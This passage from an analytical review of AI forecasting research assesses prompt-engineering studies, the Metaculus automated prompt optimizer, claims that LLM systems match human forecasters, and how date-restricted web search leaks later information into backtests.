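For the second study, Schoenegger and colleagues kept the same 100 questions and added two models, o1 and o1-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. They combined nine prompts that had looked helpful in the simpler analysis into ten longer ones. They also added three prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt-writing tools and five adapted from earlier papers on forecasting.

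Again, no prompt was significantly better. The top-scoring prompt combined all the helpful-looking prompts from research on human judgement. It beat the average prompt by 0.009 and the control by 0.017, but neither difference was significant after correction.

One prompt, which superforecasters had written for ForecastBench, made forecasts significantly worse in the main analysis. It has the model restate the question as a claim, give odds that the claim is true, and think of two or three related statements that would make it more or less likely. The model then gives new odds assuming each statement is true, and settles on a final figure. This odds-ratio prompt scored 0.023 worse than the average prompt and 0.016 worse than the control, although the second difference was not significant after correction. Its average forecast was 50%, while the averages for whole models ranged from 41.5% to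 44.8%, so the same skew in the questions that helped the base-rate prompts may have hurt this prompt's score.

The second study guards against some kinds of luck. If a prompt scored best in the first study because its exact wording happened to suit one model, that advantage might disappear with the new wordings and the two new models. But the questions had the same outcomes in both studies, so a lean towards No that helped in the first would help again in the second. The control prompt was also the same, so if it had been unlucky on these questions, every new prompt would have an unfair advantage over it.

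Reusing the questions favoured the earlier winners, so a significant gain in the second study would have been hard to interpret. The lack of one is more informative. Base Rate First and Chain of Thought had each beaten the control by 0.016, but a prompt that combined them beat it by only 0.007. The comparison is not exact, because the second figure includes the two extra models. A fresh set of questions would have tested the winners much better than new wordings on the old set.

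### How small an effect the study could detect

A non-significant result means little unless we know how large a gain the study could have detected. With a standard error of 0.0055, a prompt needs a true gain of about 0.015 for an 80% chance of passing a single test at the 5% level, or about 0.02 with the correction for 37 prompts. A prompt with a true gain of 0.010 would have passed the corrected test only about one time in ten.

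Even these figures are probably optimistic. The mixed-effects model accounts for questions differing in their average effect, but not for one prompt helping all four models on the same question. If the models' errors are correlated in this way, 400 forecasts contain little more information than 100, and the standard error could be up to twice as large.

Prompts that differed by only a sentence or two also changed individual forecasts more than one might expect. The standard deviation of the difference in Brier score on a single forecast ranged from 0.07 for the warning about overconfidence to 0.17 for Bayesian Reasoning, with most prompts near 0.11. The comparison of two whole FutureSearch systems implied a standard deviation of about 0.065. Schoenegger and colleagues used a single answer for each forecast, and averaging several runs would probably have reduced the spread. With a standard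 deviation of 0.11, a developer testing one model needs about 950 questions for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.010 in Brier score.

The study therefore rules out large gains from these prompts on these questions, but not gains of 0.01. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) later tested seven model versions on football matches, comparing asking for the match score first with asking for outcome probabilities first. Asking for the score first changed the Brier score by −0.0008 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.0044 to 0.0029. This interval excludes an effect of 0.01, but the test covered only one small prompt change and one sport.

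### Evolved prompts and invented conversations

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, used a genetic algorithm to search for prompts automatically, as an alternative to changing the model itself. The algorithm keeps a population of prompts, scores them, and makes new ones by altering or combining those that scored well. The evolved prompts barely affected performance.

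Levy reports this in an appendix without scores or a number of questions, so "barely" could still cover a gain of 0.01. The result is still informative, because a search that keeps the top scorers should show some apparent gain from selection alone. Training had a much larger effect in the same project, raising a small Qwen model's score from −1.66 to −0.42 on a logarithmic measure of agreement with Polymarket prices, where zero is the maximum. That measure rewards matching the market rather than predicting outcomes, so it cannot be converted into a Brier score.

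Other prompts can make forecasts much worse. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) compared two prompts by giving 12 models 464 Metaculus questions with summaries of relevant news. In the direct prompt, Lu told the model that it was a superforecaster and asked for a probability. In the narrative prompt, Lu asked for a script, set on the day the question resolved, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the event. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-4 was good at naming Grammy winners when it wrote a scene about a family watching the ceremony.

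Lu tested the narrative prompt on two sets of questions from different periods, a check that Schoenegger and colleagues' study lacked. On 334 questions from July to September 2024, the prompt made 11 of the 12 models worse, and the average Brier score across models rose by 0.040. On 130 questions from October to December, it made ten worse, and the average rose by 0.030. OpenAI's o3 went from 0.135 to 0.199 on the first set and from 0.138 to 0.154 on the second. The size of the effect on any one model is therefore uncertain, but the prompt made most models worse on both sets.

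Two Qwen models were the exceptions. Qwen3-235B did slightly better with the narrative on both sets, while Qwen3-32B did worse on the first and 0.035 better on the second. Standard errors on the smaller set were 0.015 to 0.022, so these could be real differences between models or noise.

With the narrative prompt, the two Claude Sonnet models assigned a probability of about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. Platt scaling might have corrected some of this error, but it could not have recovered information that a model did not use while writing dialogue.

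### Old models and no search

Newer models have replaced all six that Schoenegger and colleagues tested. Telling a model to reason step by step should help less if it already does so, and the results for o1 and o1-mini were much like those for the others. But newer models may follow long instructions better, so good prompts could now help more. Benjamin Wilson of Metaculus used an automatic prompt search and found gains for GPT-4.1 and its smallest version, but not for DeepSeek-R1.

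The lack of search is a more serious limit. In the first study, the models' average Brier scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, not far from the 0.25 that constant 50% forecasts would score. A prompt can't supply recent information that the model lacks, such as last week's temperature in Clermont-Ferrand. If an agent can search, a prompt can also influence what it looks up, which sources it trusts and when it stops, so prompts might matter more there.

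*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) found that an elaborate prompt did not change the Brier score (0.131) of an agent that ran its own searches. The prompt did improve the score of a different model, which was given research, from 0.141 to 0.129.

Selection on noise (d) is the best-supported explanation for why some prompts seemed to help in Schoenegger and colleagues' first study. A lean towards No that suited the question set (c) may explain part of the rest. A small gain in skill (a) is also possible, because the study could not reliably have detected one. The harm from the narrative prompt recurred in a second period, so noise does not explain it. This effect may depend on the model (b), since there were exceptions among the Qwen models.

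## The Metaculus prompt optimizer, on held-out and live questions

An automatic search can try far more prompts than Schoenegger and colleagues wrote by hand, and it can revise them based on their failures. It is also more likely to select a prompt that scored well by luck. Benjamin Wilson built such a search for Metaculus and described it in *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting* (June 2025). Metaculus tested the optimized prompts for GPT-4.1 on held-out questions, where they beat the standard prompt. In a live tournament a few months later, an optimized GPT-4.1 prompt scored below the standard one.

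### How the search works

The control was the prompt that Metaculus already used for its own bots. It tells the model that it is a professional forecaster interviewing for a job, and that the world usually changes slowly. Before giving a probability, the model writes down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to No, and one that leads to Yes. The prompt was a strong baseline, having won the Metaculus bot tournament for the first quarter of 2025 when used with OpenAI's o1 and articles from the news search service AskNews.

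Wilson selected yes-or-no questions on Metaculus that were still open, had opened in the previous 18 months and had more than 15 forecasters. The split was 112 questions for training and 230 for testing. The forecasting model received news from AskNews but not the background text that normally accompanies a question. The optimizer ran separately for GPT-4.1, its smallest version GPT-4.1-nano, and DeepSeek-R1:

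1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the search service Perplexity researched the internet and proposed 25 prompts, starting from the control.
2. The forecasting model answered every training question once with each prompt, and the optimizer scored the answers.
3. Gemini wrote 25 new prompts based on the five top scorers. It either revised a prompt, after seeing the reasoning behind its worst forecasts, or combined several prompts.
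4. The optimizer repeated steps 2 and 3 until it had tested 100 prompts.
5. The best two to four prompts then ran once on the 230 test questions.

The third step makes the optimizer do more than select prompts by luck, because Gemini can identify a mistake and write advice to prevent it. But this step also adds a second way to overfit. Advice that improves the forecasts on two training questions about court cases may be useless or harmful on other questions, and the optimizer keeps it if the training score goes up. The test questions guard against both this and lucky selection.

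### Scoring against the crowd

With every question still open, there were no outcomes to score. Wilson used the community prediction instead, in what Metaculus calls the expected baseline score:

100 × [c × (log₂ p + 1) + (1 − c) × (log₂(1 − p) + 1)]

Here p is the bot's probability of Yes and c is the community prediction. The result is the baseline score the bot would earn on average if the event really had probability c.

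Suppose the community prediction is 10% and a bot forecasts 20%. The bot's ordinary baseline score will be +67.8 if the answer is No and −132.2 if it is Yes. The expected baseline score weights these by 0.9 and 0.1, which gives 47.8. A bot that also forecasts 10% gets 53.1, the maximum expected score for this question.

The expected score is less noisy than a score based on outcomes. If the true probability is 10%, the second bot's lead of 5.3 points is accurate, but the outcome of a single question would never produce a lead of that size. The second bot scores 17 points more than the first if the event does not happen and 100 points less if it does. A developer scoring on outcomes would need about 350 independent questions like this one for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and would have to wait for them to resolve. The expected score gives the difference immediately. Some noise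 remains because prompts still do better on some questions than others, and a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

The drawback is that the score measures only agreement with the crowd. It equals the maximum score for the question minus a penalty for distance from the community prediction c (100 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The maximum is the same for every prompt, so the optimizer ranks prompts only by how closely their forecasts match the community prediction. On the test questions the maximum averaged 38.8, about what it would be if the crowd had given every question a probability of either 15% or 85%.

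Now suppose the bot at 20% is right, perhaps because it has read news that most of the crowd has not yet taken into account. On outcomes, it would average 27.8 points and the bot that copied the crowd 21.4. The expected baseline score still puts the copier 5.3 points ahead. In general, if q is the true probability, the real lead of one forecast over another is the measured lead plus

100 × (q − c) × (difference in their log-odds, base 2).

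In this example the correction is 100 × 0.1 × 1.17 = 11.7 points, which changes −5.3 to +6.4. Errors in the community prediction have little effect on a comparison of two prompts if they are unrelated to how the prompts differ, because the corrections average out over many questions. They are more harmful when a prompt moves forecasts towards the crowd's mistaken predictions, because the optimizer scores that as an improvement.

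### Results on the held-out questions

Metaculus reported these average scores on the 230 test questions, with 90% intervals. The first and second prompts had the two highest training scores.

| Model | Control prompt | First optimized prompt | Second optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.35 ± 7.96 | 0.40 ± 7.09 | 11.72 ± 4.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.02 ± 6.28 | 21.53 ± 4.02 | 19.72 ± 4.27 |
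| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.30 ± 3.90 | 16.28 ± 6.63 | 18.11 ± 3.52 |

The clearest gain is for GPT-4.1-nano, where the second prompt beat the control by 18 points. That gain is unlikely to be due to chance, even if the two sets of scores are treated as independent. But the starting point was very low, since with the control prompt the model did worse than always predicting 50%.

For GPT-4.1, the first prompt beat the control by 6.5 points, closing about a quarter of the gap between the control and the crowd. If the two sets of scores are treated as independent, the interval around that lead is about ±7.5 points, so the true lead could be zero. A paired comparison would be more precise, and the lead would be significant at the 5% level if the scores on individual questions correlate at about 0.5 or more, which is plausible for two prompts on one model. Wilson called the improvement moderate and planned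 to run more precise statistics.

Neither optimized prompt beat the control on DeepSeek-R1, although the differences are within the noise. DeepSeek also refused some questions under some prompts, so the scores may not be fully comparable. Optimized prompts often fail to beat the original outside forecasting too. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran six optimization methods on four tasks, three times each, with Claude Haiku. The optimized prompt did worse than the unoptimized one in 49% of the 72 runs, but all six methods helped on one task.

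The optimized prompts may have helped mainly by preventing a handful of very bad forecasts. For each of the three models, the prompt with the lowest score also has the widest interval. An expected baseline score cannot exceed 100 but can drop to −897, so a wide interval probably means that a few forecasts went badly wrong. If the crowd is at 50% and the bot forecasts 1%, the score is −233. Seven such forecasts among 230 would lower a prompt's average score by 7 points, which is more than GPT-4.1's control trailed by. According to Wilson, the best GPT-4.1 prompts were rather long and relied heavily on red and blue teaming, in which the model argues both for and against its own view. That could plausibly prevent very bad forecasts.

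Harmful prompts were easier to find than helpful ones. Many of the prompts the optimizer tried scored below the control, some clearly, and the bad scores recurred on the test questions. Schoenegger and colleagues had found the same asymmetry with their hand-written prompts.

### Moving the prompts to other models

Wilson also tried the two GPT-4.1 prompts on four other models. Both prompts beat the control on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini but did worse than the control on DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (run without extended reasoning). Metaculus tentatively concluded that an optimized prompt carries over to models from the same company but not to others.

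Four models are too few to establish this pattern. If each result were a coin flip, two successes at OpenAI and two failures elsewhere would occur one time in 16, and Wilson seems to have proposed the pattern after seeing the results. The models also differ in ways other than which company made them. The results count against the simpler idea that the search had found forecasting advice that is good for any model, because such advice should not have left two of the four models worse off, unless both results were bad luck.

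Transfer to another model is evidence that the gains don't come from a quirk of GPT-4.1. But all five models were tested on the same 230 questions and against the same crowd, so if the GPT-4.1 prompts exploited some peculiarity of those questions, the other OpenAI models could benefit from it too.

Wilson checked whether the expected baseline score ranks models sensibly. In the live tournament of early 2025, o1 had beaten DeepSeek-R1, and both had beaten GPT-4o. Their expected scores on the 112 training questions gave the same order, though the intervals overlapped. Three models would fall into that order by chance one time in six, so this is mild support. A score that separates o1 from GPT-4o may still be too crude or too biased to choose between two prompts for the same model.

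### The live reversal

Metaculus entered GPT-4.1 in its Fall 2025 bot tournament both with an optimized prompt and with the control prompt. It published the result on 16 May 2026, in a second part of the prompt analysis. According to the summary in *AI forecasting in 2026*, the optimized prompt averaged +2.76 per question and the control +4.71, over 351 to 354 questions. These are presumably spot peer scores, which decide the tournament and compare the bots' forecasts when a question closes.

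The optimized prompt thus trailed by 1.95 points. That gap may be noise, depending on how much the two bots' scores vary. The optimized bot's results from the following season allow a rough estimate of that variation. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, ranked 65 of Metaculus's own bots against each other on the Spring 2026 questions. The optimized GPT-4.1 bot averaged 6.84 on 297 questions, with a 95% interval from 3.10 to 10.57. This implies that its score on a single question has a standard deviation of about 33 points.

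If scores had the same spread in the fall, the interval around the difference of −1.95 would be ±4.8 if the two bots' scores were uncorrelated and ±3.4 if they correlated at 0.5. The correlation would have to be about 0.84 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Two versions of GPT-4.1 that read similar news will make some of the same mistakes, but peer scores already subtract much of what makes a question hard for everyone, so a correlation that high would be surprising. The reversal could easily be noise, and the two prompts may be equally good.

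The live result is harder to reconcile with a gain as large as the one on the test questions. That gain was 6.5 baseline points, which corresponds to about 4.5 peer points because peer scores use natural logarithms. The optimizer had used only yes-or-no questions, which made up 56% of the Spring 2026 tournament. If the optimized prompt helped only on those, and the mix in the fall was similar, the expected live gain falls to about 2.5 peer points. With a correlation of 0.5, the live interval runs from −5.4 to +1.5 and excludes both figures. With no correlation, it extends to +2.9 and excludes only the 4.5-point gain.

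However, the gain on the test questions was uncertain. With the same correlation of 0.5, its 95% interval runs from about zero to 13 baseline points. Both results are reasonably consistent with a small true gain that looked too large in the first test and disappeared in the second, or with no gain at all. Neither result gives much reason to think that the optimized prompt makes GPT-4.1 forecast worse.

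If anything, the Spring 2026 ranking favors the optimized prompt. The optimized bot finished seventh of the 65, slightly ahead of two newer models, GPT-5.2 at its standard setting (6.47) and Grok 4 (6.17). GPT-4.1 with the control prompt was not among the top 12 that Metaculus listed, the last of which averaged 5.89. If the control was still running, it trailed the optimized prompt by about a point or more and the order had flipped again, but a one-point lead would also be well within the noise.

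### Why the gain might have disappeared

Metaculus has suggested several reasons why the optimized prompt did not help in the live tournament, none of which it has tested.

One is that community predictions can be stale. The optimizer used questions that had been open for up to 18 months, and people don't update their forecasts on old questions every time there is news. A model that reads recent news and moves to 20% is then penalised because the crowd is still at 10%, as in the example above. Four rounds of selection might therefore favour prompts that make the model react too little to news. This would hurt in the tournament, where, at least in Spring 2026, each question was open for only an hour and a half and the bots had no older crowd forecast to match. This explanation is plausible, but it requires the crowd's delays to be common and large. Repeating the comparison only on questions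 where many people had recently updated would test this.

The second reason applies even when the community prediction is fresh: it is an opinion, so a prompt that reproduces it also reproduces its errors. This seems a weak explanation for GPT-4.1, because a weak forecaster that moves towards a much better one should usually improve. By Metaculus's figures, the community prediction has ranked in the top ten on the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016, and GPT-4.1's forecasts with the control prompt were far from it. The objection is more convincing for strong systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots trailed Metaculus's professional forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. When a bot that good disagrees with the community prediction, the community prediction may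 well be wrong.

A survey of bot makers after the Fall 2025 tournament offers weak support for both reasons. Among prize winners, those who evaluated their bots against the community prediction tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.32 (p = 0.08). Metaculus notes that the pattern did not appear when comparing winners with non-winners, and that the survey covered many other habits, some of which would correlate with scores by chance.

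Testing the optimizer for both problems would not require another tournament. Many of the 230 test questions must have resolved since June 2025, and Metaculus published the data from its runs, so anyone could score the original forecasts on the outcomes and see whether the optimized prompts still lead. This score would be noisier than the expected score, but it would be based on what happened instead of on opinions.

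Third, the optimizer scored single forecasts, while Metaculus's live bots forecast each question five times and submit an aggregate. This matters if the optimized prompts helped mainly by preventing wild answers. Suppose the control prompt produces a wild answer in one run out of ten, at random. A single forecast is then wild 10% of the time, but the median of five is wild less than 1% of the time, because at least three of the five would have to be wild. Aggregation would therefore give the control most of the benefit that the optimizer had found, without making the optimized prompt worse. Of the suggested reasons, this one fits the published numbers best, because the control's interval on GPT-4.1 was 1.5 times as wide as those of the optimized prompts. It can explain why an optimized prompt lost its lead, but not why it fell behind the control. It would also fail if the wild answers came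 from the model misreading a question the same way every time. Running both prompts five times on the old test questions would settle this fairly cheaply.

The last reason is that the questions were unrepresentative. Wilson selected questions that were open on one day, which favoured long-running ones. A question open for a year is 52 times as likely to be caught this way as one open for a week. But the Spring 2026 tournament's questions were about events in the next few months, and 44% of them required a number or a choice among several options. The live bots also received the background text that the optimizer had left out. Advice that suits distant yes-or-no questions may not help a bot forecast next month's petrol price. Breaking down the live difference by question type would help test this, although with about 350 questions each group would be small.

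These explanations can all be true at once. The test set of 230 questions could not reveal any of them, because it had the same target and mix of questions as the training set of 112, and both used single forecasts.

The held-out result makes selection on noise (d) an unlikely explanation for the gain on GPT-4.1-nano, but noise could still account for much of the smaller gain on GPT-4.1. Leaked outcomes cannot explain either gain, because the questions were still open. The failures on DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 suggest that the skill is limited to certain models (b). The live result is evidence against a general gain (a) as large as the one measured on the test questions, but not against a small one. It is about equally consistent with a gain confined to one kind of question and a gain that depended on features of the test (c), such as scoring single forecasts by their agreement with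 the crowd.

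## Claims of human-level accuracy checked on other questions

The Metaculus optimizer changed only a prompt. In 2024 and 2025, three research groups built whole systems with search, reasoning steps and corrections, and reported that these systems came close to or matched human crowds or experts. All three claims rest mainly on backtests, so their value depends on whether the systems had access to information from after the forecast date, and on how they did on questions from other sources or periods.

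### A system tuned before June 2023 and tested after

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with three stages: search, reasoning and aggregation. First, a language model writes search queries about the question and its sub-questions, such as campaign finances in an election. Two news services return articles, and GPT-3.5 rates each one's relevance from its title and first 250 words, then summarises the relevant ones. GPT-4 receives the 15 most relevant summaries, restates the question, argues for each outcome, weighs the arguments, and checks its answer against base rates. Three versions of this prompt produce one forecast each. A second GPT-4, trained further on forecasts that beat the crowd, adds three more. The system then combines the six forecasts with a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out the extremes.

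The researchers split 5,516 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms at 1 June 2023. The 3,762 training questions and 840 validation questions had resolved before that date, and the 914 test questions opened after it. The researchers used the validation questions to choose the prompts, the number of articles and the averaging rule, then scored the finished system on the test questions.

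The system's Brier score on the test questions was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowd and 0.208 for the best model without search. FutureSearch, which declared its conflict of interest as a competitor, objected in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* (2024) that the 0.03 gap between the system and the crowd is large by the paper's own standard, which treats 0.02 as a large margin. The score no longer represents the leading models, which have probably caught up with superforecasters on one benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026).

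The gain of 0.029 over a plain model appeared on questions that came after all the tuning, so lucky tuning cannot explain it. The system scored 0.186 without the extra training and 0.206 without search as well, so search contributed 0.020. The prompt, which the researchers had picked from 15 candidates, contributed only about 0.002, in line with the small effects that Schoenegger and colleagues found later. Splitting the questions by date prevents models from remembering outcomes, but search can still return an article that someone updated after the forecast date.

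When the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the system led the crowd by 0.047 on the validation questions (0.199 against 0.246) but by only 0.002 on the test questions (0.238 against 0.240). Three things could have inflated the validation lead: the researchers had tuned the system on those questions, they singled out this condition because the system did well there, and GPT-4's training data probably covered much of the period in which the questions resolved. The test removed all three advantages at once, so its result is a better estimate of the lead but can't show why the lead shrank.

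The test questions still contained some hints. A question of the form "Will this happen by a given date?" can resolve early only if the event happens. Halawi and colleagues spaced the forecast dates between a question's opening and its official closing date, because dates counted back from the resolution would have given away the answer. Paleka and colleagues nevertheless found that at least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset had resolved early, so a system could deduce their answers. If a system would otherwise have scored its average of 0.179 on these questions, getting them all right would improve its mean by 0.038 × 0.179 = 0.007, as much as the extra training added.

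### FiveThirtyNine and the Metaculus crowd

In September 2024, Long Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety released FiveThirtyNine, a bot built on GPT-4o. They described it in *AI forecasting bots incoming* (2024) and in a technical report, *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. GPT-4o writes search queries, summarises the facts, weighs reasons for and against, adjusts for the negativity of news coverage, and gives a probability. The Center for AI Safety's *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* reported that the bot was 87.7% accurate on 177 Metaculus questions, compared with 87.0% for the crowd.

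The Brier scores listed in *AI forecasting in 2026* are less favourable to the bot. Its original forecasts scored 0.0999, which is worse than the crowd's 0.0952. Phan and colleagues then applied Platt scaling to the bot's forecasts, which improved its score to 0.0934. They did not scale the crowd's forecasts, and FutureSearch suggested that a fair test would scale both. There are too few questions for either ranking to mean much. If the difference between bot and crowd varies as much from question to question as the difference between the two FutureSearch systems in the first section, the 95% interval on the difference in average score is about ±0.010, five times the bot's lead after scaling.

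Danny Halawi then ran the bot's published code on 324 other questions that opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. The crowd also did worse on these questions, so they were harder, and the relevant figure is the 0.054 gap between the two scores. Even if the gap varied across questions with a standard deviation of 0.2, three times the FutureSearch figure, the interval would be only ±0.022. Halawi had built a competing system and posted this check informally. One commenter wanted someone else to review the method before trusting it.

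Critics also found two ways for later information to reach the bot, the first of which was the model's memory. Phan and colleagues assumed that GPT-4o had a knowledge cutoff of October 2023, but Halawi noted that it had information about Mike Johnson becoming speaker of the US House of Representatives at the end of that month, the subject of a Metaculus question. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) reports that the model also seemed to have information about an earthquake in November. Paleka and colleagues got a version of GPT-4o to give the date of a mid-November meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi by telling it that its knowledge cutoff was in November. They caution that the press had already discussed a visit by October, so the date may have been a guess.

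The second was search. A critic searched for "Israel attack on Iran", the subject of one of the bot's example questions, and restricted the results to before October 2023, but the top result, dated 2022, contained updates from April 2024. In a reply on the prediction market Manifold, AdamK, apparently the co-author Adam Khoja, pointed to the bot's own date checks. The critic then confirmed that the code looks for tags giving the date of an article's last update, but doubted that the tags are reliable.

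The bot also discarded articles that obviously contained later information. This filter can't catch everything, and Paleka and colleagues explain that it may raise scores even when it works. Before it was updated, a discarded article may have pointed towards the wrong outcome and would then have misled a forecaster reading it at the time, but the bot never sees it.

The claim of parity did not hold on the other questions, but it's unclear which of these problems caused the drop from near-parity to a gap of 0.054. Halawi used the bot's own search code, so search leaks should have helped on his questions too, unless the pages for those questions had been updated less. Memory would explain the drop only if many of the original 177 questions had resolved soon after October 2023. The original set may also have been unusually easy for the bot. Metaculus offered to cover the costs of entering the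 bot in its live series, where neither search leaks nor memory could have helped it.

### AIA Forecaster and the superforecasters

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, made a more careful case for a system built at Bridgewater AIA Labs. Ten agents, which run on OpenAI's o3 by default, research a question independently, choosing each search based on the results of the last. A supervisor model looks for disagreements among the agents and runs more searches to resolve them. If the supervisor is highly confident in a new forecast, that forecast replaces the average of the ten. Platt scaling then pushes the result away from 50%.

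The table gives Brier scores on four sets of questions. The first two come from ForecastBench, whose 2024 round included a survey of superforecasters. The third consists of 322 prediction markets, each forecast on five dates.

| Questions | o3 alone | AIA Forecaster | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, original set (498) | 0.1221 | 0.1076 | 0.1110 (superforecaster median) |
| ForecastBench, updated set (602) | 0.1262 | 0.1099 | 0.1152 (superforecaster median) |
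| Past markets (1,610 forecasts) | 0.1324 | 0.1258 | 0.1106 (market price) |
| Live markets (64) | not tested | 0.1002 | 0.1111 (market price) |

The leads over superforecasters have p-values of 0.15 and 0.09, so they could be due to chance. Together with the size of the leads, these p-values imply that the system was at most about 0.003 worse than superforecasters on these questions, if nothing leaked. This calculation ignores the randomness of the model's own answers. The second question set is an updated snapshot of the same benchmark and probably shares many questions with the first, so the two results are not independent.

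As with FiveThirtyNine, the lead depends on Platt scaling. Without it, the average of the ten agents scored 0.1140 on the original set, and the supervisor improved this to 0.1125, still worse than the superforecasters' 0.1110. But Alur and colleagues also applied Platt scaling to the superforecasters' median, and the AI system stayed ahead even at the scaling strength that gave the superforecasters their best score.

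They also took that strength, √3, from earlier theoretical work instead of fitting it to the benchmark, although 2.27 would have scored better on these questions. Their comparison of methods provides a rare measurement of how well a fitted correction carries over to other questions. Platt scaling improved the score by 0.0069 when they fitted it on the benchmark itself, leaving out the question being scored each time, and by 0.0036 when they fitted it on the questions that Halawi and colleagues had released. For isotonic regression, a more flexible correction, the improvements were 0.0043 and 0.0006. About half of the gain from Platt scaling and most of the gain from isotonic regression therefore depended on fitting to the same kind of question as those being scored.

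Other parts of the system had less protection. Alur and colleagues report results for more than a dozen variants of the aggregation and correction steps on the same 498 questions behind the headline result. By the formula in the first section, the best of 16 equally good versions would appear about 0.005 better by luck on this many questions. That is more than the lead of 0.0034, though variants of one system usually differ less than the formula assumes.

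On the past markets, the system's advantage over o3 fell from 0.0145 to 0.0066, and the market price was more accurate than the system. The supervisor also stopped helping. In a comparison of base models, the pipeline without it scored 0.1242, slightly better than the full system's 0.1258. Both differences are small enough to be noise, and an efficient market may leave less room for improvement. Still, the scaffold helped less on these questions than on those from ForecastBench.

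Alur and colleagues had a language model flag search results that contained later information, and checked 502 of them by hand. They estimated that about 1.65% of all search results leaked such information. Before the supervisor and Platt scaling were applied, the system scored 0.1159. Removing the flagged results changed the score to 0.1161, and replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags changed it to 0.1166.

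These checks make it unlikely that leaks produced most of the result, but they are weaker than they look. The hand-checked sample contained 25 leaks, and the model had missed nine of them. The second check requires five flags, so a question with one decisive leak passes it. A low leak rate per search result can also affect many questions. If ten agents each ran five searches and leaks occurred at random, a rate of 1.65% would put at least one leak into 56% of questions, though leaks probably cluster on certain topics, which would make the share smaller. Memory may also have played a small part. Alur and colleagues give o3's knowledge cutoff as May 2024 in one place and October 2023 in another. If May is right, the cutoff falls less than two months before the July 2024 forecasts, and Paleka and colleagues advise leaving a gap of a few months.

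The live test avoids these problems. In August 2025, the system forecast open markets without seeing their prices, and 64 of them closed within days. It scored 0.1002 with search. Without search it scored 0.3609, much worse than constant 50% forecasts would. This is strong evidence that search helps even when no outcome can leak. The system's lead of 0.011 over the market price could easily be chance with 64 questions, as Alur and colleagues acknowledge. The test also didn't include superforecasters or an alternative version of the scaffold, so it doesn't support the claim of parity or the design choices.

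### How often date-restricted search leaks

A search engine's date filter can let later information through because it uses the date recorded for a page, while the agent reads the page's current version. Alur and colleagues asked a search service about the shares of the fashion company Tapestry as of July 2024 and got the July 2025 price, because a page contained a live price display. Wikipedia articles have the same problem, since search services usually return the latest version. The order of results can also reveal later events, as in the "jan 6" search that Paleka and colleagues ran. In the discussion of FiveThirtyNine, one commenter pointed out that articles whose predictions came true are likely to rank higher later, while mistaken ones become harder to find. Even perfectly preserved old pages would not prevent this if a present-day search engine ranked them.

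El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how common such leaks are. They took 393 resolved Metaculus questions and had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each. They ran the queries on Google and DuckDuckGo, restricted the results to before the day the question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question from each engine. The model gpt-oss-120b then rated each page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (the page reveals the answer). On 134 pages that people had also rated, its ratings matched theirs 76% of the time, counting 0 and 1 as the same, and most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings.

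| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one major leak (rated 3 or 4) | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41% | 55% |

Pages for older questions leaked later information more often, presumably because they had been online longer and gathered more updates. On Google, 46% of pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

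Checking a page's stated date would miss some leaks. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Leaks can also come from what a page omits. For "Will there be a US-Iran war by 2024?", Google returned a timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and listed no war.

El Lahib and colleagues then tested how much leaks improve forecasts. They used 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page revealing the answer, and had gpt-oss-120b forecast each question with different sets of pages. The model scored 0.244 with no pages (lower is better), 0.242 with an average of 74 pages free of later information, and 0.108 with about five pages containing major leaks. The median score fell from 0.102 to 0.014, equivalent to raising the probability of the correct answer from 68% to 88%.

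This result is close to a worst case because the researchers chose questions with known leaks and removed the harmless pages that would normally surround the leaked ones. The same model rated the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have missed the same clues in both roles. An ordinary agent would gain less on average, but the improvement of 0.134 is more than ten times the differences that developers usually try to detect.

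### Why tuning can favour leaks

Alur and colleagues found that later information in search results can distort a comparison between models. When they tried different models in their system on the past markets, it scored best with gpt-oss-120b. Its score of 0.1076 (lower is better) was much better than the 0.1242 it scored with o3, and also beat the market price. A developer choosing a model by score would have picked gpt-oss-120b. Alur and colleagues called the score a mirage, because about 17% of the model's news queries had returned information from after the forecast date, affecting 57% of the benchmark.

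Many changes that make an agent better at research also make it better at finding leaks. An agent that reads whole pages instead of short extracts, asks follow-up questions, or seeks out regularly updated trackers will find more legitimate evidence, but it will also see more text added after the forecast date.

A new version of a scaffold could find no additional legitimate evidence but reach pages revealing the answer on 12% of questions, up from 4%. If each leak improves the score by 0.134, as in the audit, the new version would gain 0.011. The gain would reappear on held-out questions if the scaffold used the same search engine, and adding more of these questions would only make the gain look more certain.

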